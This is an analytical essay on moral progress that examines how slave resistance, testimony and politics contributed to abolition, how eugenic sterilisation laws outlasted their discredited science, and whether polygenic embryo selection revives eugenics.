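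Abolition put those who adopted it first at an economic disadvantage. In the 35 years after Britain banned its slave trade, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210%. Other countries could reasonably conclude from these figures, which left out the harm to enslaved people, that slavery was profitable.

The contrast is not perfect, since many parents resisted when England made vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853. A useful discovery also does not improve the morals of the people who spread it. When the Spanish doctor Francisco de Balmis took the vaccine to the Americas, he kept it alive by passing it from one child's arm to the next, and in Havana he bought three enslaved girls to carry it to Mexico.

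Agreement also proves less when it is forced. When laboratories in rival countries get the same result, each one adds evidence because each could have found otherwise. The signatures on Britain's treaties add much less, since Britain bought some and extracted others with warships. Haiti's abolition of slavery is stronger evidence because it went against the wishes of every great power. Between 1811 and 1819, Haiti's small navy stopped three slave ships carrying a total of 808 Africans.

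### Can people come to believe what they were forced to accept?

People who adopt a belief under pressure can later come to hold it because of the evidence or arguments for it. Most people first accept that the continents move because a teacher tells them so, and some later study the evidence. The Mormons' change of mind about polygamy suggests that something similar can happen with a moral rule. A useful way to check whether it has happened is to look at what people do once the pressure is gone.

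Brazil abolished slavery largely through pressure from its own people. British naval force had helped end its slave trade in 1850, but there was no such foreign threat in the 1880s, when Brazilian lawyers, journalists and former slaves campaigned against slavery itself. Enslaved workers left the coffee plantations in large numbers, and the army declined to hunt them down. In May 1888, parliament freed those who were still enslaved, without compensating their owners. None of the African and Asian colonies that became independent after 1945 made slavery legal again as a rejection of European rule, although many repealed other colonial laws. Fear of foreign disapproval may have played some part, but so, surely, did the fact that many of their citizens had enslaved ancestors or had done forced labour themselves.

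After federal troops stopped protecting Republican governments in the American South in 1877, white politicians there took the vote from most Black citizens and leased prisoners, most of them Black, to mines and plantations. They did not bring back legal ownership of people, but the Constitution forbade it, so this is weak evidence that they thought slavery was wrong.

Mauritania banned slavery before there was general agreement in the country that it was wrong, and there still isn't. The 1981 decree set no punishment for owning a slave, and the country made it a crime only in 2007. Since then, former slaves have brought cases against their masters, but the courts have convicted few of the masters.

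## Did the protests of the enslaved correct moral error as experiments correct theories?

Former slaves in Mauritania were protesting before the government banned slavery in 1981. For centuries, enslaved people elsewhere had run away, rebelled and described their treatment. Some philosophers think such protests do for morality roughly what failed predictions do for science. People harmed by an arrangement resist it, which makes it harder to maintain. If this is right, correcting a moral error doesn't depend entirely on the goodwill of the people who profit from it.

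### Railton, Cohen and Anderson

The most general version of the argument comes from Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*. He starts with a roof that has collapsed under snow. We can explain the collapse by saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker, because "ought" is short for a fact about what such a roof needs in order to stand. He thinks that facts about what is morally right can explain events in a similar way:

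1. An arrangement is right to the extent that people would approve of it if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally.
2. An arrangement that ignores a group's interests creates a potential for discontent.
3. The discontent comes into the open when the group gains resources, when repression weakens, or when people stop believing that nothing can change.
4. The group and its allies then press for its interests to count, which pushes the rules towards the standard in step 1.

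This process can start without anyone believing that the society is unjust. Members of a neglected group may lose morale or stop obeying well before they call their treatment unjust.

Railton expects at best an uneven trend over the long run, and only for groups that can organise. He himself cites plantation slavery in the Americas, a brutal system that arose late in history and lasted hundreds of years. His theory predicts that rules against theft and assault will develop early, because almost anyone can be a thief or a victim, but that rules against slavery will come late, because owners can harm slaves far more easily than slaves can harm owners.

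Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, applies a similar idea to slavery, arguing that its injustice is part of the reason it ended. According to *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays by Joshua Cohen*, a review of his work, slavery was unjust because it conflicted with slaves' material well-being, autonomy and dignity. This conflict led slaves to resist, which was costly for their owners, and led other people to oppose slavery on moral grounds, and both the resistance and the opposition weakened slavery.

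A critic could accept all of this history and still say that the slaves' interests and the owners' costs fully explain it, and that calling slavery unjust adds nothing to the explanation. Cohen's conclusion follows if the injustice of slavery consists in the damage to the slaves' interests, but that is a philosophical claim rather than a historical one.

Elizabeth Anderson (2015) is more concerned with what powerful people fail to see. She argues that moral principles are tools for settling conflicts, so people with power tend to apply them in their own favour. American abolitionists often appealed to the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated, but the appeal mostly failed against racism. Anderson concludes that moral progress also requires people to correct their biases and to try out new rules in "experiments in living" to see what happens. Those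 whom the old rules wronged need to take part, because they know things that the powerful don't.

*Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) argues that this also helps with the problem of judging the past by present values. We can ask whether people changed a norm through a process that reduces bias, without first assuming that the new norm is better. This is an advantage, but somebody still has to decide which attitudes are biases, and slave owners thought the abolitionists were biased.

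### Revolts at sea

Shipboard revolts are a good test because shipping records show both how often they happened and what they cost. The economic historian David Richardson counted 392 revolts on slave ships between about 1650 and 1860, along with 93 attacks from the African shore, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery*. Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson (2001) estimate in *The Costs of Coercion* that 8% to 10% of voyages had some kind of insurrection.

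Captains spent considerable sums preparing for revolts, and might take twice the usual number of crew. *Iberian Dominance and the Intrusion of the Northern Europeans* describes how the ship's carpenter built a huge spiked barrier across the deck, with cannon pointing at the enslaved men in front of it. In fair weather the crew shackled the men to two long chains during the day.

These precautions worked like a tax on the trade. Suppose they add a fraction *t* to the price of a captive, and let *e*<sub>d</sub> and *e*<sub>s</sub> measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. The number of captives *N* then changes by about

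$$\frac{\Delta N}{N} \approx -\,t\,\frac{e_d\,e_s}{e_d+e_s}.$$

If both responses equal 1, an extra cost of 18% reduces the trade by 9%. These inputs are only illustrative, but the result is close to Richardson's estimate that resistance kept about 600,000 people from being shipped in the long eighteenth century, when traders shipped more than six million. For the whole history of the trade, he estimated one million, more than five times the number navies later freed from captured ships. Nobody can observe voyages that never took place, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about prices.

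The rebels themselves rarely gained anything. Most died on board or were soon captives again, and African traders often seized and resold those who got back to the coast. Taylor (2009), in *If We Must Die*, studied nearly 500 rebellions and found a few in which the captives took the ship and returned to freedom. A larger group of plotters was more likely to win but also more likely to include an informer. If each of 100 plotters has a 1% chance of talking, the plot stays secret only about 37% of the time.

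The cost of revolts never ended the trade. Eltis (2007), in *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, notes that governments suppressed it while slave prices were higher than ever, which suggests that it was still very profitable. Revolts had also become rarer. More than a quarter of all captives left Africa after 1807, but fewer than 5% of the 565 recorded acts of resistance date from those years. Captives had as much reason to rebel as before, but they had less opportunity. British patrols had made it risky to wait off the coast with captives on board, so traders increasingly held them in stockades on shore until the ship was ready to leave. The crossing also became faster, and the share of children among the captives rose from 16% to 42%. *Iberian Dominance* concludes that the British navy had unintentionally made shipboard revolts rarer.

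### Saint-Domingue, Jamaica and Virginia

The revolt that began in August 1791 in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, was far larger. Enslaved people burned hundreds of plantations in the north of the richest colony in the Americas. By 1793 France was at war with Spain and Britain, and its commissioner in the north, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, needed soldiers. In August of that year he declared the slaves there free. In February 1794 three delegates from the colony, including Jean-Baptiste Belley, a former slave, took their seats in the National Convention, which then abolished slavery in all French colonies.

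France declared in 1789 that all men are born free, yet it kept slavery for more than four years after that. This supports Anderson's view that principles alone do little against the interests of the powerful. But the French also needed an army, so their decision to end slavery is poor evidence that the revolt had changed their moral beliefs. Napoleon sent troops in 1802 to retake control of the colony, and most of them died in the fighting or of yellow fever. He later called trying to subdue the colony by force a great mistake, but he regretted the defeat rather than slavery.

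Many historians regard this revolution as the trigger for the end of slavery in the Americas. It showed that slaves could defeat a great power, and it removed the largest market for captives. But planters in Cuba bought more slaves to produce the sugar that Saint-Domingue no longer sold, and the slave trade reached its highest annual level in 1829. Slave owners elsewhere mostly took the revolution as a reason to tighten control, and cited its killings of white people as proof that emancipation would end in massacre.

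In Jamaica, Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, planned a strike for the days after Christmas 1831, in which workers would refuse to return to the fields unless their owners paid them wages. The strike became a revolt of up to 60,000 people, many of whom believed that the King had already freed them and that their owners were hiding the news. Railton notes that oppressed groups often rise when someone denies them a right they think they already have. The rebels killed 14 white people. More than 500 enslaved people died, over 300 of them by execution, and the authorities hanged Sharpe in May 1832.

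White mobs then burned Baptist and Methodist chapels, and missionaries sailed to Britain to describe what had happened. One of them, William Knibb, addressed large meetings and gave evidence to committees of both houses of Parliament. Officials also began to fear that another revolt would cost more than emancipation. The antislavery campaign was already putting pressure on Parliament, but the revolt probably made Parliament act sooner and made a gradual plan harder to defend.

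Two other revolts show how much a revolt's effect depended on who heard about it. *Tacky's Revolt* (Brown, 2020) treats a Jamaican rising of 1760 as part of a wider Atlantic war with roots in Africa. The rising killed about 60 white people, more than Sharpe's revolt of 1831, and led to harsher laws, because Britain had no antislavery movement to make use of it. In August 1831, four months before Sharpe's revolt, Nat Turner led a revolt in Virginia that killed about 55 white people. Virginia's legislature debated ending slavery that winter and voted 73 to 58 not to act. It then banned Black people from preaching. Many of the legislators owned slaves and all lived among them, while hardly any of the voters who elected the British Parliament did either.

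The best evidence in *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) comes from the years after emancipation. White abolitionists had generally pictured freed people as wage workers on the same plantations. In Saint-Domingue, Toussaint Louverture ordered freed people back to the plantations under military discipline. They resisted, and in independent Haiti most families eventually farmed their own small plots. In Jamaica, freed people founded villages away from the estates. Anderson argues that by contesting such terms, freed people won more freedom than many abolitionists had argued for and partly corrected racist ideas about Black people.

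### What readers learned from former slaves

In 1783, Olaudah Equiano told the British campaigner Granville Sharp about the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown more than 130 captives into the sea. The ship's owners had claimed insurance for them as lost cargo. Sharp tried and failed to have the crew prosecuted for murder, but the case Equiano had brought to him became a standard part of the argument against the slave trade.

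In 1789 Equiano published his life story, which went through nine editions in his lifetime. British readers knew the slave trade mainly through merchants, sailors and planters. Equiano described it from a captive's point of view, including the heat and stench of the hold and his fear that the white crew would eat him. The literary scholar Vincent Carretta later found two records that give South Carolina as Equiano's birthplace, so Equiano may have based the African chapters on other people's memories. He had certainly been a slave, and he bought his freedom in 1766.

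Mary Prince's account came out in London in 1831, while Parliament was hearing that slaves were well treated. She described working in salt ponds until boils ate into her legs, and an owner who flogged a pregnant woman so badly that she lost her child and later died. She also said that all slaves want to be free, and few British readers had ever heard a slave's view on that.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, showed readers of his *Narrative* (1845) that some of their evidence about slavery was worthless. A rich planter, Colonel Lloyd, once asked a man on the road whether his master treated him well. The man did not recognise Lloyd as his owner and said no. Some weeks later Lloyd sold him to a Georgia trader without letting him say goodbye to his family. Slaves who knew such stories told visitors and other strangers that they were happy. Douglass added that Northerners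 had mistaken the slaves' songs for a sign of contentment, when the songs came from misery.

### How complaints were discounted

Even when former slaves spoke openly, listeners often did not believe them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defines testimonial injustice as giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about the kind of person they are. It wrongs the speaker and deprives the listener of knowledge. Prince's editor, Thomas Pringle, had his wife and other women examine Prince's scars, and he printed a letter confirming them. Douglass's book opened with letters from two white abolitionists. Audiences had doubted that such a good speaker could have been a slave, so he named his owners, although this helped them find him.

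A short calculation shows how much prejudice can destroy. Let *a* be the chance that a slave reports cruelty if cruelty is common, and *b* the chance of such a report if cruelty is rare. After *n* independent reports, a listener's odds that cruelty is common should be

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^n.$$

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, five reports multiply the odds by 243. But a listener who thinks that slaves would complain just as often under kind owners sets *b* equal to *a*. The ratio *a*/*b* is then 1, and even a thousand reports leave the odds unchanged.

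Slavery's defenders had several theories that explained away resistance. Jamaican planters blamed missionaries for the revolt of 1831, which many people still call the Baptist War. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana doctor, claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease he named drapetomania. He recommended treating slaves kindly, like children, and whipping those who seemed discontented. If running away was a symptom, no number of runaways could count as evidence against slavery. Doctors who blamed every death on bleeding the patient too late protected their theory in the same way.

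The law blocked complaints more directly. Courts in the American South would not hear a slave's evidence against a white person, and most British colonies had similar rules until the last years of slavery. Douglass described an overseer, Austin Gore, who shot a slave named Demby in front of other slaves. Nobody brought Gore to trial, because none of the witnesses could legally testify.

From 1836 the US House of Representatives also set aside every petition about slavery without discussing it, under what became known as the gag rule. In 1837 the former president John Quincy Adams asked whether the House would accept a petition that appeared to come from slaves. The House resolved by 162 votes to 18 that slaves had no right to petition. The gag rule partly backfired, because many Northerners who cared little about slavery objected to losing their own right to be heard. Petitions increased,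 and the House dropped the rule in 1844.

The evidence that slavery made people miserable came largely from the enslaved, whom owners could frighten, sell or kill. Soviet officials could also punish people for reporting a failed wheat crop, but the crop would fail whether or not anyone reported it.

### If injustice causes revolts, why did slavery last?

Privileged people rebel too, so unrest can't by itself show who has been wronged. The Southern slaveholders who went to war in 1861 had far more soldiers than any earlier slave revolt. If we measured injustice by the size of the uprising, the threat to slavery would look worse than slavery. Enslaved people may be unable to protest at all, because they lack the money, weapons and freedom to meet that let other groups protest even small losses.

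Railton has a good reply. He never treats pressure as the standard of what is right. A rebellion draws attention to some people's interests, and we then have to judge the arrangement by counting everyone's interests equally. Southern owners' wish to control the labour, families and freedom of four million people would easily fail that test. But the reply makes protest less like an experiment. Physicists could check a gravitational-wave detector with pulses of known energy, but nobody can check unrest against a known amount of injustice. People have to interpret unrest by a moral standard, and the owners' standard left out the interests of the people they enslaved.

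The long history of failed revolts is a harder problem. Literary Hub's *How Indigenous West African Communities Resisted the European Slave Trade* describes a revolt led by Amador on the island of São Tomé in 1595. More than half of the island's 10,000 to 12,000 enslaved people joined, and it lasted three weeks. Slavery in the Atlantic world continued for almost three more centuries. Sentience Institute, which studies past movements for lessons about animals, quotes the historian Robert Fogel as saying that slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years". If revolts count as criticism, Fogel was wrong, but that criticism achieved very little for most of that time.

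The historian Eugene Genovese argues in *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979) that the aims of slave revolts changed. In his account, the slaves of the ancient world did not try to overthrow slavery as a social system. Many later rebels wanted to escape and build a separate community, or to punish a particular abuse. In the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, some rebels set out for the first time to end slavery altogether and win a place among modern nations. On this view, rebels challenged slavery itself only once people could imagine a society without it.

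Cohen can also reply that injustice made slavery fragile but did not determine when it would collapse, just as a badly built roof may stand for decades until a heavy snowfall. This is plausible, and it fits Jamaica, where the revolt of 1831 mattered because a campaign in Britain was ready to use it. But if the theory allows a delay of thousands of years, anyone waiting for correction can take little comfort from it. Most of the timing must also still be explained by the politics that historians of abolition already study.

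Protest corrected some mistakes of fact. An honest reader of Douglass could no longer take a slave's smile as evidence of happiness. Protest also made slavery more expensive and more dangerous to keep. But it could not reliably make owners care about the facts it revealed, and most owners who lost their slaves lost them because somebody with more power took the slaves' side or because the slaves won a war.

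### Victims who cannot protest

Some victims have no way to organise. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that much past progress came from groups who spoke up for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes, and that societies can't rely on this for many of the remaining moral problems. Chickens, for example, can't strike or petition. People slaughter about 200 million of them a day, which is an enormous wrong if chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to.

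Animals react to bad treatment, and farmers notice when the reaction costs them money. Crowded hens, for example, peck and injure one another. Many farmers trim the birds' beaks, which reduces the injuries but not the crowding. Slave traders did something similar when they built barriers on deck.

Railton discussed this difficulty in a footnote about children and future generations, who can't exert pressure themselves. Any pressure on their behalf has to come from people who have come to count their interests as part of their own. This has happened for animals, as when Parliament passed a law against cruelty to horses and cattle in 1822, eleven years before it voted to free the slaves. Sympathy is selective, though. People in a London street could see a carter beating his horse, but few people today see inside a chicken shed.

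People not yet born are even less able to protest. Those who will live with our mistakes can object only after we have made them, when it may be too late to correct them. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on many views it is good to create happy lives, so deciding not to create them could be a serious loss, even though the people who would have lived them could never object.

If digital minds can have interests, which nobody knows, they may be the hardest case. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could design them never to complain, and even to enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad for them. Colonel Lloyd sold a man to Georgia to punish one honest answer, but the makers of such minds would not need punishment to prevent complaints. They also could not use the absence of complaints to judge whether they were doing wrong.

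## What ended eugenics, better science or moral revulsion?

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Over the next century, governments in North America, Europe and Japan had doctors sterilise roughly half a million people under eugenic laws, many of them by force. Victims had little chance of stopping this by complaining, because the officials who classed them as mentally unfit also decided whether to believe them.

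Eugenicists made an empirical error in thinking that single genes cause poverty, drunkenness or "feeble-mindedness", a label that doctors put on people with intellectual disabilities and on many others who were merely poor, badly schooled or pregnant outside marriage. They made a moral error in thinking that the state may stop people from having children in order to improve the population. Someone can make either error without the other. A government could forcibly sterilise people with a condition that really is hereditary, and someone who believes in genes for poverty could still think the state should let poor people have children.

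### A gene for loving the sea

The American biologist Charles Davenport founded the Eugenics Record Office in New York State in 1910 to collect family histories. He noticed that naval officers often came from seafaring families, and in 1919 he attributed this to a gene for loving the sea. He thought the trait was inherited much like colour blindness because it showed up only in men, but the navy had only male officers. Allen's *Eugenics and Modern Biology* describes how eugenicists extended this kind of reasoning to alcoholism and pauperism.

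In 1912 the psychologist Henry Goddard published a popular book about two branches of an American family he called the Kallikaks. One branch was respectable and the other, he said, was full of feeble-minded people, which he took as evidence that a single gene caused feeble-mindedness. The two branches had also grown up in very different homes. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026) note in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* that scholars later found embellishment and fabrication in his work. But leading geneticists believed him. Reginald Punnett of Cambridge had already written that "Education is to man what manure is to the pea", meaning that education helps a person but does nothing for that person's offspring.

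The first serious objection came from another eugenicist. In 1913 David Heron, a statistician at Galton's laboratory in London, attacked the American family studies as careless. The British biologist Lancelot Hogben published a much broader critique in 1931. In 1938 the physician Lionel Penrose reported that the disabilities of 1,280 patients at an institution in Colchester had many different causes, some genetic and some not. He later argued that a slight improvement in living conditions could easily outweigh any change in a population's genes over one generation.

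### Ninety generations

In 1917 Punnett calculated how fast sterilisation would succeed if feeble-mindedness was recessive, as Goddard claimed. People have a recessive condition only if they inherit the harmful version of a gene from both parents. People with one copy are healthy carriers.

Let *q* be the share of all copies of the gene that are harmful. If people choose partners at random, a fraction *q*² of them have the condition and 2*q*(1 − *q*) are carriers. If doctors sterilise everyone who has the condition, only carriers pass the gene on, and its frequency in the next generation falls to *q*/(1 + *q*). After *n* generations it is

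$$q_n = \frac{q_0}{1 + n\,q_0}.$$

If one person in 100 has the condition, *q*₀ is 0.1. Reducing the rate to one in 1,000 takes about 22 generations, and reducing it to one in 10,000 takes 90, or about 2,700 years. Progress is slow because most of the harmful copies are in healthy carriers, who still have children. At the start, 18 people in 100 are carriers and only one has the condition, so carriers hold 90% of the copies. By the time the condition affects one person in 10,000, carriers hold 99%.

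Opponents of sterilisation were delighted with these figures. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a committed eugenicist, replied in 1924 using Punnett's own assumptions. He showed that the number of cases would be divided by (1 + *q*₀)² after one generation, a fall of 17.4%, and would be down 41% after three. Fisher was concerned with how much public money and misery the first step would save, rather than how long it would take to eliminate the condition almost completely, as Punnett had been. He added that feeble-minded people tended to marry each other, which would make sterilisation work faster.

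The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold objected on more practical grounds that only about one in twenty certified patients had a certified parent, so sterilising patients could prevent at most 5% of cases. On Punnett's assumptions, about 19% should have had an affected parent. The gap was a hint that the genetics was wrong, though it could also mean that such patients already had few children.

Geneticists generally understood the arithmetic and went on supporting eugenic measures, as the historian Diane Paul and the biologist Hamish Spencer showed in *The Hidden Science of Eugenics* (1995). Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* likewise reports that most of them still thought affected people should not be allowed to have children. Herbert Jennings, an American geneticist who knew how slow selection would be, wrote in 1930 that failing to prevent even one such birth would be a crime. Punnett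 himself concluded that eugenicists needed to find the carriers and limit their breeding too. The formula gives the size of the effect, but whether a 17% fall is worth a forced operation is a moral question, and people who saw no great harm in the operation had no reason to change their minds.

What happened to Fisher's number supports this. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) describes how Britain's Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of his article, then dropped the figure by the end of 1930 because asylum doctors found it absurd. The Society kept campaigning for sterilisation anyway. Parliament rejected its bill in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89, and 130 of the opponents were Labour members. They doubted that people classed as mentally deficient could consent, and they suspected that the measure was aimed at the working class. The Society then argued that the poor deserved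 the same access to sterilisation as the rich. Some disabled people wrote to ask for the operation, which shows that the wrong lay in compelling people to have it rather than in the surgery itself.

### Two timelines

| Period | Science | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 1907–1919 | Heron attacks the American family studies (1913); Punnett publishes his calculation (1917) | Indiana passes the first sterilisation law (1907) |
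| 1920s | Fisher replies to Punnett (1924) | The US Supreme Court approves forced sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) |
| 1930s | Hogben's critique (1931); Penrose's survey (1938); geneticists' manifesto and closing of the Eugenics Record Office (1939) | Britain rejects sterilisation (1931); Germany passes a law (1933); Sweden's law takes effect (1935) |
| 1940s–1950s | Penrose succeeds Fisher in London (1945) | Japan passes a law (1948) and widens it (1952) |
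| 1960s–1970s | Penrose's department drops "eugenics" from its name (1963) | Sweden (1975) and many American states repeal their laws |
| Since 1980 | | Oregon performs its last operation (1981); Japan repeals its law (1996); its Supreme Court condemns it (2024) |

In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman who had become pregnant after a rape. The state claimed that she, her mother and her baby were all feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the eight-to-one majority that "Three generations of imbeciles are enough". The baby, Vivian, later made her school's honour roll. The judges had relied on false evidence, but Holmes's reasoning would have been just as objectionable if the evidence had been true.

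The scientific side looks like self-correction, with some qualifications. In 1935 the Carnegie Institution, which funded the Eugenics Record Office, asked outside scientists to review it. The reviewers found the office's records useless for studying human heredity, and the office closed at the end of 1939. That year the American geneticist Hermann Muller and more than twenty colleagues argued in a manifesto that nobody could compare people's genes fairly while some lived in poverty and others in comfort. They rejected theories of superior races and classes. But they still supported eugenics, as Science News accurately reported in its headline, *Plan for Improving Population Drawn by Famed Geneticists* (1939), and hoped that parents would voluntarily choose to pass on the best genes.

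Others also kept a eugenic goal and adjusted it to the improved science. J. B. S. Haldane, the British geneticist, argued in *Heredity and Politics* (1938) that knowledge of human heredity did not justify Germany's compulsory sterilisations, though he stayed open to guiding human evolution scientifically. Fraser Roberts and Slater (1948), in *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics*, accepted that single genes rarely explain the differences between normal people, but still made a case for a practical eugenics.

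On the legal side, the number of operations varied enormously between countries.

| Country | Main period | People sterilised |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1934–1945 | about 400,000 |
| Sweden | 1935–1975 | about 63,000 |
| United States | 1907–1981 | more than 60,000 |
| Japan | 1948–1996 | about 25,000 |

The totals measure slightly different things. Sweden's law allowed doctors to operate without the patient's consent, as *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists* notes, but many of the women in the Swedish total asked for the operation, and historians disagree about how many were forced. A signed request is weak evidence of free choice, because officials could make sterilisation a condition for an abortion or for release from an institution. For the United States, *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?* counts 18,552 mentally ill people sterilised by 1940, half of them in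 California. The larger US total also includes people classed as feeble-minded or epileptic.

### When the law outlived its science

Japan passed its law in 1948, nearly a decade after the Eugenics Record Office had closed. The law's stated purpose was to prevent the birth of "inferior descendants", but parts of it could not be justified by any theory of genetics, true or false. From the beginning it covered people with leprosy, which the text correctly treated as an infection. In 1952 the parliament extended it to mental illness and intellectual disability that were not hereditary.

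The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2024) describes how officials applied the law. In 1953 a ministry notified prefectures that doctors could use restraint, anaesthetics or deception on people who refused an operation, if this was truly unavoidable. In 1954 and 1957 officials complained that the number of operations was below target. One plaintiff's wife had lost her hearing through an illness at the age of three, so she could not have passed her deafness on. When she became pregnant in 1960, her mother took her to a hospital, where doctors performed an abortion and sterilised her, counting the mother's consent as the couple's.

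In the United States too, officials found new reasons when the old ones failed. North Carolina sterilised about 7,600 people, most of them after 1945. By then its eugenics board relied less on claims about bad genes and more on the claim that poor women would be unfit mothers and a burden on public welfare. Disproving the genetic claims would not have weakened that argument.

News of the harm also spread slowly because doctors often told patients that they were having some other operation. When surgeons sterilized Carrie Buck's younger sister Doris in 1928, she believed they were removing her appendix. She and her husband tried for years to have children, and she learned the truth only about half a century later. Patients deceived in this way could not protest, and their cases would look like successes to an inspector.

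### Weighing the causes

Because of genetics, the movement lost its expert backing, its money and, in Britain, its university base, but its laws remained after the science was discredited. Specialists took roughly 26 years to abandon the simple single-gene account, counting from Heron's attack to the closing of the Record Office. The moral error took much longer to correct. Pennsylvania's governor, Samuel Pennypacker, vetoed a sterilisation bill in 1905 because he thought it cruel to helpless people whom the state had promised to protect, yet most American and European laws survived until the 1970s, about 70 years later.

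The Nazi example had less immediate effect than many people suppose. American institutions had sterilised about 36,000 people by 1941, and around four in ten of the operations came later. This fits poorly with Eugenics Archive's claim that American programmes continued until their association with Nazi eugenics discredited them. Aylward and colleagues are closer to the truth when they write that programmes in the US and Canada went on unabated after the war. In the 1930s some Americans had admired Germany's sterilisation law, and the eugenicist Popenoe printed its full text in *The German Sterilization Law* for readers of the *Journal of Heredity*.

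Many scientists who knew better had also kept quiet. In 1934 a member of Britain's Genetical Society asked it to contradict Nazi claims about "Jewish blood", but the members voted ten to five against letting their committee comment. Fisher never changed his mind about eugenics. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* stresses that he wanted sterilisation to be voluntary. Yet in a 1948 reference for a geneticist who had worked with the Nazis, he wrote that he was sure the party had sincerely wished to benefit the German people. British academic eugenics ended largely because Penrose replaced him.

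Moral opposition could stop a law before the science was settled. Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in December 1930, and mainly Catholic countries passed few laws allowing it. In Canada, Alberta sterilised about 2,800 people between 1928 and 1972, while Catholic Quebec never passed a sterilisation law, although doctors in both provinces could read the same journals. The Church rejected contraception in general, so its objection had little to do with disability rights, but it still protected people from sterilisation.

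The timing of the repeals is the best evidence that rights mattered. Alberta repealed its law in 1972, Virginia in 1974, Sweden in 1975 and California in 1979. No discovery in genetics explains that cluster. In those years patients, women, disabled people and Black Americans were winning legal protection from officials who claimed to know what was good for them. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilised two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 12 and 14. Their mother, who could not read, had marked the form with an X and thought she was agreeing to contraceptive injections. The family sued, and the case led to federal rules on consent. Other causes of the repeals included the contraceptive pill, which made sterilisation less useful to welfare officials, and the emptying of the big institutions.

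Disabled people did much of the campaigning against Japan's eugenics law. Yuho Asaka, a disabled woman, embarrassed the government by describing the law to an international audience during a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. Parliament removed the eugenic clauses two years later but offered no compensation, and in 2006 the government was still telling a UN committee that sterilizations under the law had been legal.

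Victims of Japan's forced sterilisation law began to sue in 2018. The next year parliament promised each victim 3.2 million yen (then about $29,000). TRT World's *Japan passes a law to compensate victims of forced sterilisations* reported that at least 16,500 of the 25,000 people sterilised had not consented. In July 2024 the Supreme Court held that the law had violated the constitution from the start. The judges based their ruling on individual dignity and equality, according to JURIST's *Japan top court finds forced sterilisation law unconstitutional* (2024). They also refused to let the state use a 20-year limit on claims to avoid liability. A new law then raised the payment to 15 million yen.

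Few victims have received compensation. Approved cases had reached 2,061 by the end of September 2026, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定*. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Meets with Forced Sterilization Victims* adds about 59,000 abortions to the number of people harmed, and quotes a lawyer who thinks some victims have never heard of the law and others still cannot speak out.

Changes in the treatment of patients and disabled people seem to have done most to end eugenic policy. The memory of Nazi Germany helped, because it gave campaigners a comparison that officials wanted to avoid. Science discredited the theory of eugenics but did not end the policy. Lawsuits by victims mostly came too late to end the laws, though they made governments admit what they had done.

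### Does embryo selection revive the error?

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. Clinics have long tested embryos for single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis. Some companies now also calculate polygenic scores, which add up thousands of tiny genetic influences to predict a trait. Medindia's *Hidden Ethical & Legal Risks in IVF Embryo Selection* dates the sale of these scores in the United States to 2019. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes Herasight, a company that screens embryos for disease risk, height, longevity and IQ.

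Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, thinks the word fits embryo selection. Defenders reply that nobody is being forced. Pelliccioni (2026), in *Against Designer-ish Babies*, disagrees with *The Economist* but fairly presents its main argument that parents want the best for their children. Somebody has to pick an embryo anyway, and clinics already judge embryos partly by their appearance under a microscope.

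The two sides are often arguing about different errors. On the empirical error, the critics have a good case against much of the advertising. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the testing company Genomic Prediction, who imagines offering parents a child with three times the usual chance of getting into MIT. The same article warns that some apparently genetic effects arise because genetically similar people also live in similar places and circumstances, which was also the problem with Davenport's naval families.

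A rough calculation shows what is at stake. If a score has a correlation *r* with a trait whose standard deviation is σ, the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of *k* embryos over a random one is

$$\Delta = \frac{i_k\, r\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where *i*ₖ is the average height of the best of *k* random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos. The √2 is there because siblings differ less than strangers do. For IQ, σ is 15. If a score explained 10% of the differences between people, the gain would be about 4 points. If half of that came from shared circumstances, it would be under 3. Two strangers typically differ by 17. Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil.'*, apply that phrase to most of the traits on sale, but they also expect the scores to improve.

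Better scores would remove that objection and make others more pressing. Martschenko and Trejo fear that only the rich will benefit, since one company charges $2,500 per embryo on top of the price of IVF. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) criticises screening firms for pushing parents to compete from the first moments of a child's life. Many disabled people object that selecting against a condition implies that those who live with it should not have been born. Defenders can answer that a couple who avoid a disease in their own child are not judging anyone else's worth.

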